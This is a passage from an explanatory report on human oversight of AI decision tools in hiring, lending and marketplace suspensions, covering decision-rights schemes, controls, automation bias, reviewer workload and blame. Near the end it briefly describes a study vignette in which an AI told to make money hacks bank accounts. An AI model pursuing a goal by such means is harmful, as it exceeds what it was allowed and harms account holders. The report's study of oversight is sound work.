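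Some evidence of the effect comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of their AI advice. Recruiters with better AI made less effort and were less accurate than those with worse AI, mostly because of how the more experienced recruiters responded. But Agarwal and colleagues found only a small effect in fact-checking, too small to justify withholding information from people. Both experiments varied the advice, not who made the final decision, so an employer that changes who decides should measure its own recruiters' reading times before and after.

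### Two schemes for allocating decisions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in June 2026 by the MIT research centre CISR, offers managers a simpler method. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly data determines the answer) and risk (the consequences of a mistake). It then divides each decision into framing (defining the problem, the limits and what counts as success), acting (gathering information, weighing options and carrying out the choice) and learning (monitoring results and changing the system).

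| Type of decision | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: low ambiguity, low risk | The company sets rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential: low ambiguity, high risk | The company sets its risk tolerance and firm limits | AI within those limits, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
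| Exploratory: high ambiguity, low risk | People and AI, adjusting as they go | AI, while people monitor it | The people who use the AI |
| Strategic: high ambiguity, high risk | Executives | People, with AI support | Executives |

Leaders at One New Zealand, a telecoms company, decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. The company uses that rule to determine which customer interactions AI can handle alone.

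The most useful part of the scheme is that it makes someone responsible for learning. At the employer with 1,000 applications, nobody had reconsidered the vendor's default cut-off of 60. But MIT CISR based the scheme on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and did not test whether companies that use it make better decisions.

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a scheme based on risk alone. They grade how much the system influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be, considering how likely the mistake is and whether anyone would notice it in time. At the highest combined risk, a person has primary authority and the system only supports the decision ("human in command"). At medium risk, a person approves each output before it takes effect ("human in the loop"). At lower risk, the system acts alone while people monitor it ("human on the loop").

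A tool's influence depends on how staff use it, so grading that influence requires an audit first. An employer that believes its managers ignore the scores will grade the tool's influence as low and give it the least oversight, even though the scores may determine most decisions. The MIT scheme has a different weakness, because it defines risk by financial, operational and reputational impact. A company could therefore call a wrongful rejection low-risk because the applicant bears almost all of the loss.

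### A job application, a loan and a suspension

The table applies both schemes to decisions at the invented organisations.

| Decision | MIT CISR | Kandikatla and Radeljić | What neither settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an applicant at the first sift | Exploratory if only the employer's loss counts, strategic if the applicant's does | A person approves each rejection, or has primary authority | What to do when nobody has time to read the applications |
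| Deciding a loan referred to an officer | Consequential if repayment data can settle it, strategic if it cannot | A person has primary authority | Whether the officer or the tool is more accurate |
| Suspending a seller for suspected fraud | Consequential if the rules are clear, strategic if they are not | A person has primary authority | What happens to the account until somebody is free |

MIT CISR asks whether companies should use AI in hiring but never places hiring in its scheme. Neither possible placement suits a first sift, because treating it as exploratory would mean experimenting on applicants, and executives cannot lead 1,000 small decisions. The loan is hard to place in either scheme. Kandikatla and Radeljić put a loan officer in command in their worked example but write elsewhere that credit approvals typically need only a human in the loop.

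In the employer's audit sample of unopened applications, only one of the 50 that scored below 60 was worth an interview. Where the law allows it, the employer could openly let software reject low scorers, with a notice and a route to human review. It should read a larger sample first, because the true rate could easily be one in ten. The recruiter could then spend about 28 hours reading the 330 applications left over when the vacancy closed, which included a higher share of good applicants. The employer should also drop the career-gap question, since good applicants were most common among the people it rejected.

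The lender should keep showing the recommendation on most files. Self-employed applicants may be an exception, because officers approved far more of them when the recommendation was hidden. Officers should decide those cases without seeing the recommendation, but only if repayment data shows that they judged these applicants better than the tool did.

At the marketplace, a person should decide every suspension, because a seller can lose most of their income during a nine-day appeal and may have an explanation that isn't available to the software. Deciding 6,000 suspensions a year at twenty minutes each would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. Software could hold a suspicious payment for a few hours until a moderator is free, which would protect the buyer without closing the seller's shop.

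## Building controls into the decision point

The marketplace can assign every suspension decision to a person, but this will last only as long as somebody has time to review the cases. If its one trained moderator goes on leave in December and nobody fills in, a manager will probably let the software suspend accounts for a few weeks and may never switch it back. Each decision point on the map therefore needs an owner who would notice such a change and a control that stops anyone from making it quietly.

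### Owners and working controls

The owner of a decision point should be a named person, not a department, and should have the authority and budget to change what happens there. Someone who owns the point in name only, as the recruiter owned the cut-off of 60, cannot do this job.

A working control either changes what happens to a case or stops the case, and it leaves a record. An instruction to "review applications carefully" does none of these. The table lists an owner and a control for each of the employer's decision points, assuming the employer has dropped the career-gap question and now openly lets software reject low scorers.

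| Decision point | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Head of HR operations | The software accepts no question that rejects people until the owner approves it |
| Score cut-off | Head of recruitment | Each round, a recruiter reads 50 random rejections without seeing the scores |
| Closing the vacancy | The recruiter's manager | The button stays locked until somebody has opened every application that scored 60 or more |
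| Recruiter's review | The recruiter | The score appears only after the recruiter has recorded a verdict |
| Interview | The hiring manager | The score appears only after the manager has saved the interview notes |

The recruiter's manager is responsible for closing vacancies because she decides how many posts each recruiter handles, and therefore how many applications go unread. The recruiter also needs the list in random order, since a sorted list would reveal the scores. People can still get around these controls. For example, a recruiter could click through 330 applications in ten minutes to unlock the button, so somebody has to monitor reading times in the log.

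*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank that built its controls into its credit-approval software. For each approved use of AI, a committee recorded the risk level, the controls required at that level, and who could approve changes to the model. Staff could not skip a validation step, and any exception needed sign-off from both the business and the risk side. At another global bank, nobody clearly owned the next step after a fraud alert, so customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet checked. The bank mapped the workflow and reassigned responsibility at each decision point.

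These accounts come from interviews with people who run such systems and include no figures on whether decisions improved. They are better evidence that banks can operate such controls than that the controls work.

### Five rights to keep apart

Owning a decision point does not mean holding every right connected with it. The table separates five rights at the invented lender.

| Right | Sensible holder | Who should not hold it |
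|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Head of lending | Whoever approves new versions |
| Override a case | The loan officer | Whoever will hear the appeal |
| Suspend the system | Any one of several people, such as the duty manager or the head of risk | Only people with lending targets |
| Approve a new version | Head of model risk | Whoever built, bought or sells it |
| Hear an appeal | A senior officer from another team | The officer who decided the case, or anyone who reports to that officer |

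The threshold and the model version are the most important pair of controls to assign to different people. Somebody who controlled both could replace the model, leave the threshold at 60, and change who is rejected without anyone else checking. At one bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, the analytics team documents the data, logic and bias tests behind its credit-limit model, an independent unit reviews the document, and internal audit verifies that both steps are complete before the model goes live.

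Appeals need a separate person for a simpler reason, which is that few people enjoy finding that they were wrong.

Several people should be able to suspend the system, because applicants can lose loans while staff wait for the right manager. Restarting it should require approval from the person who approves new versions. The lender also needs a plan for the cases that pile up while the system is off, because a manager without one will hesitate to stop it. The software decides 30,000 applications a year without an officer, so stopping it would send officers about 120 more files each working day, on top of the 40 they already read.

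*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how duties can conflict within a single job. An HR manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair scores. These duties clash if the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks less suitable. A small firm can't fill five separate posts, but it can have branches hear each other's appeals and refuse to let the vendor approve its own updates.

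### Green's case against human oversight

Most of these controls will help only if a reviewer with enough time and authority catches the system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot catch these mistakes. Of the 41 policy documents on human oversight that Green examined, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

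According to Green, none of these approaches has much evidence behind it. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one with a click. Discretion to override the system often makes decisions worse, because people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful involvement call for reviewers to understand the system and weigh all the evidence, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training. These problems reflect an old difficulty with automation, which is that an organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to check its work.

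Green also charges that oversight policies make flawed tools respectable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

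Green would therefore make an agency justify a tool before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, which is Green's view of police facial recognition. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
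| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, before an agency had people work with an algorithm, it would have to test how well they work together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. It would also have to keep monitoring them after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green bases this requirement on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

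### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues consider the same research mixed, pointing to operators who did catch a system's errors. They identify four things a reviewer needs to catch such errors, and the table applies them to the lender.

| Condition | How a loan officer could lack it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power, the ability to change the outcome | The bank's cap on overrides is used up | No cap, or a fast way to exceed it |
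| Epistemic access, enough knowledge of the case and the system | The screen shows a score but no payslips | The documents on the first screen |
| Self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention | It is the sixth hour of similar files | Breaks and a daily limit |
| Fitting intentions | The officer's bonus depends on speed | A bonus that does not |

This definition is more useful to an employer than a general verdict on whether oversight works, because it shows what to fix. But since it is a definition rather than a finding, an organisation could give its officers everything in the last column and they could still miss most errors. Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient".

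Testing would settle that, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources, while checklists are simple but may be ineffective. The objection about resources is weaker for a large lender, which can easily afford a blind review, but a firm that hires ten people a year could never collect enough cases. Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer to test against.

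Later field evidence suggests that Green's first claim is too broad. In Grimon and Mills's trial, social workers used a risk score to protect children better, but they did not simply follow it. Green already acknowledged that child-protection staff in Allegheny County had overridden many wrong scores. But both groups had information that the tool lacked, and a recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications does not have that advantage.

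Green's demand that the organisation prove its oversight works still holds despite these replies, because results differ so much between workplaces that nobody can assume a given set of reviewers will catch errors. Private employers have no city council to approve their plans, but they could publish their test results or show them to staff representatives. The law may put little pressure on them to do this. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about how design and working context cause automation bias.

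### Recording a judgement first

A recruiter who has to write down a verdict before seeing the score must think about the application first. Designers call this step a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three controls with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI's advice identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

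| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced to think first | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them follow wrong advice less often, but on questions where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It did not improve their overall results, and the averages imply that they also rejected some correct advice. The three ways of forcing people to think did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding before seeing the advice is better than a 30-second delay.

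The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking. On the stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only they improved significantly. Participants also found the forced versions more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An employer should therefore expect complaints, and a staff satisfaction survey would be a poor way to judge the control.

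Prompts can backfire too. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A loan officer who dismisses the same warning sixty times a day will stop reading it. Another approach is to give people more reason to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking it. For example, the lender could reward a whole team for the planted errors it catches.

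Recording a judgement first is still worthwhile in high-stakes work, because the log then also shows what reviewers thought before they saw the recommendation. Reviewers may enter a careless first judgement if they know they can change it, so it should be final on a random tenth of files. The screen should also hide any written rationale until the first judgement is recorded, since fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

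### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems make agreement the easier choice. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Lawyers for some of the migrants say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, according to their statement about Privacy International's complaint to the UK regulator.

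The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, that a member of staff considers each recommendation, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. The absence of targets is only a partial answer, because an official with a backlog will still be tempted by the quicker option. But none of these documents shows how often officials would have decided differently with a fairer form, so the size of the effect is unknown.

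The remedy is to make agreeing and overriding take the same effort. An officer who agrees should have to cite a fact from the file, such as "payslips for March to May match the stated income", because "agree with score" doesn't explain the decision. To save time, the organisation can ask for reasons on only a sample of files, as long as it samples agreements and overrides at the same rate. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability may make people more attentive but can also deter overrides. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, so an organisation that introduces this control should compare override rates before and after.

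### Training with known errors and second readings

Reviewers who have seen a system's mistakes in training can become better at spotting them at work, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. The training set should include real errors by the tool, taken from past appeals and overrides, and files where the tool was right. If every training file contains an error, officers will learn to distrust every recommendation. Green cites older studies which found that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The lender should therefore treat training as a supplement, and use seeded cases a few months later to check how much of its effect has lasted.

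Officers also need practice without the tool. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practicing the work that AI now does for them.

Second readings provide some of that practice. Each day the software picks a few files on which an officer agreed with the recommendation and sends them to a colleague for blind review. If one in twenty agreements is wrong, a week's sample of 50 files, at ten a day, has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong agreement.

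A bank in Lanzolla and colleagues' study did something similar before launching a lending model. It ran 100 existing client files through the model. The staff who managed those clients compared the results with their own assessments, and the model team investigated the differences. The bank approved the model only once it understood those differences, and it continued to review samples afterwards. Such a test is stronger if staff write down their assessments before they see the model's.

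### What three reviewers can do in a day

All of these controls take reviewers' time. Suppose a larger lender refers 400 applications a day to three officers. It has timed careful reviews at six minutes each, so the files need 40 hours. Each officer has about seven usable hours after breaks and meetings, which gives the team 21 hours, enough for 210 files. If the officers finish all 400 anyway, they spend just over three minutes on each, but the records still list all 400 as human decisions.

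Hurrying reviewers makes them more likely to defer to the AI's recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under heavy mental load.

The controls reduce the number of files further. Suppose that recording a first judgement and a reason adds 30 seconds to each review.

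| Use of time | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Three officers, seven hours each | 1,260 |
| Training, one hour a week per officer | −36 |
| Ten second readings, six minutes each | −60 |
| Two seeded cases, six and a half minutes each | −13 |
| Left for applications | 1,151 |

At six and a half minutes per application, each officer can review 59 applications a day, for a total of 177. The queue should stop giving an officer new applications after the 59th. The lender needs another plan for the remaining 223 a day.

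The lender could hire enough officers to review all 400 applications with the same controls, which would take seven in total. It could instead refer fewer applications to officers and openly let the software decide the other 223, accepting the legal duties that follow. It should then give the software only the kinds of applications on which its audit found the software at least as accurate as the officers, and have officers keep reading a sample of them. Or it could let applicants wait, but only briefly. After 17 working days, the backlog would reach about 3,800 applications, which would take more than 21 working days to review, so new applicants would wait longer than the 30 days US lenders generally have to reply.

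The head of lending should make this choice in writing. If nobody makes it, the officers will go back to three minutes a file.

### Who gets the blame

When a review like that fails, the easiest person to blame is the officer whose name is on the file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that they absorb the blame and protect the system.

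One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators wrongly inferred that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but notes that others had designed the control room, and that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

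Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Experiments on how people assign blame when an AI is involved have had mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome if that person worked with an AI than with another human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, and the AI did so by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the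 AI more than the user. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites two studies of automated driving with opposite results and concludes that the direction of the effect depends on the comparison. A loan officer resembles the person in the first experiment more than the user in the second, since the officer shares the task with the system and signs the result.

According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough and were in control of their actions. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight, so a lender that makes careful review impossible also loses most of its grounds for blaming the reviewer. An incident report should therefore name the people who set the threshold and the workload and approved the version, as well as the officer. The lender should not discipline officers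 for missing an error on a day when they received more than 59 files.

### When to audit again

An audit describes one version of a system with one group of staff, so some changes should prompt a new audit, which can usually be smaller than the first.

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or edited prompt | The same score may mean something different | Old files through the new version, then seeded cases |
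| Moved threshold or referral band | Different people reach a reviewer | Counts at every decision point and override rates by score band |
| Staffing cut, or more cases for the same staff | Reviewers have less time for each file | The hours calculation and review times |
| Sharp fall in overrides | Officers may have stopped checking, or the tool may have improved | Past overrides through the current version, then a blind review |

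An employee can edit a prompt in a minute without thinking of it as a new version. But changing how a question is asked can change the result, as it did in Roy and colleagues' tests, so prompt edits should need the same approval as a new model. Vendors may also update a model without saying so. The organisation can catch this by running the same 50 test files every week and comparing the results, allowing for the small random differences that some models produce.

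The rule needs to define a "sharp" fall in overrides with a number, or people will argue afterwards about whether one occurred. The invented lender's officers made 120 overrides in the first quarter after launch. If the number and mix of files stayed the same, chance alone would seldom take the next quarter's count below about 90. The count fell to 60, so a threshold of 90 would have prompted a new audit six months after launch, before overrides had almost stopped.

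Slower changes may never reach such a threshold, which is a reason to repeat the main tests every year regardless. The owner of a decision point should report the triggers, but somebody else, such as internal audit, should decide whether a new audit can wait, because an owner who has just cut the review team has an interest in delaying it.
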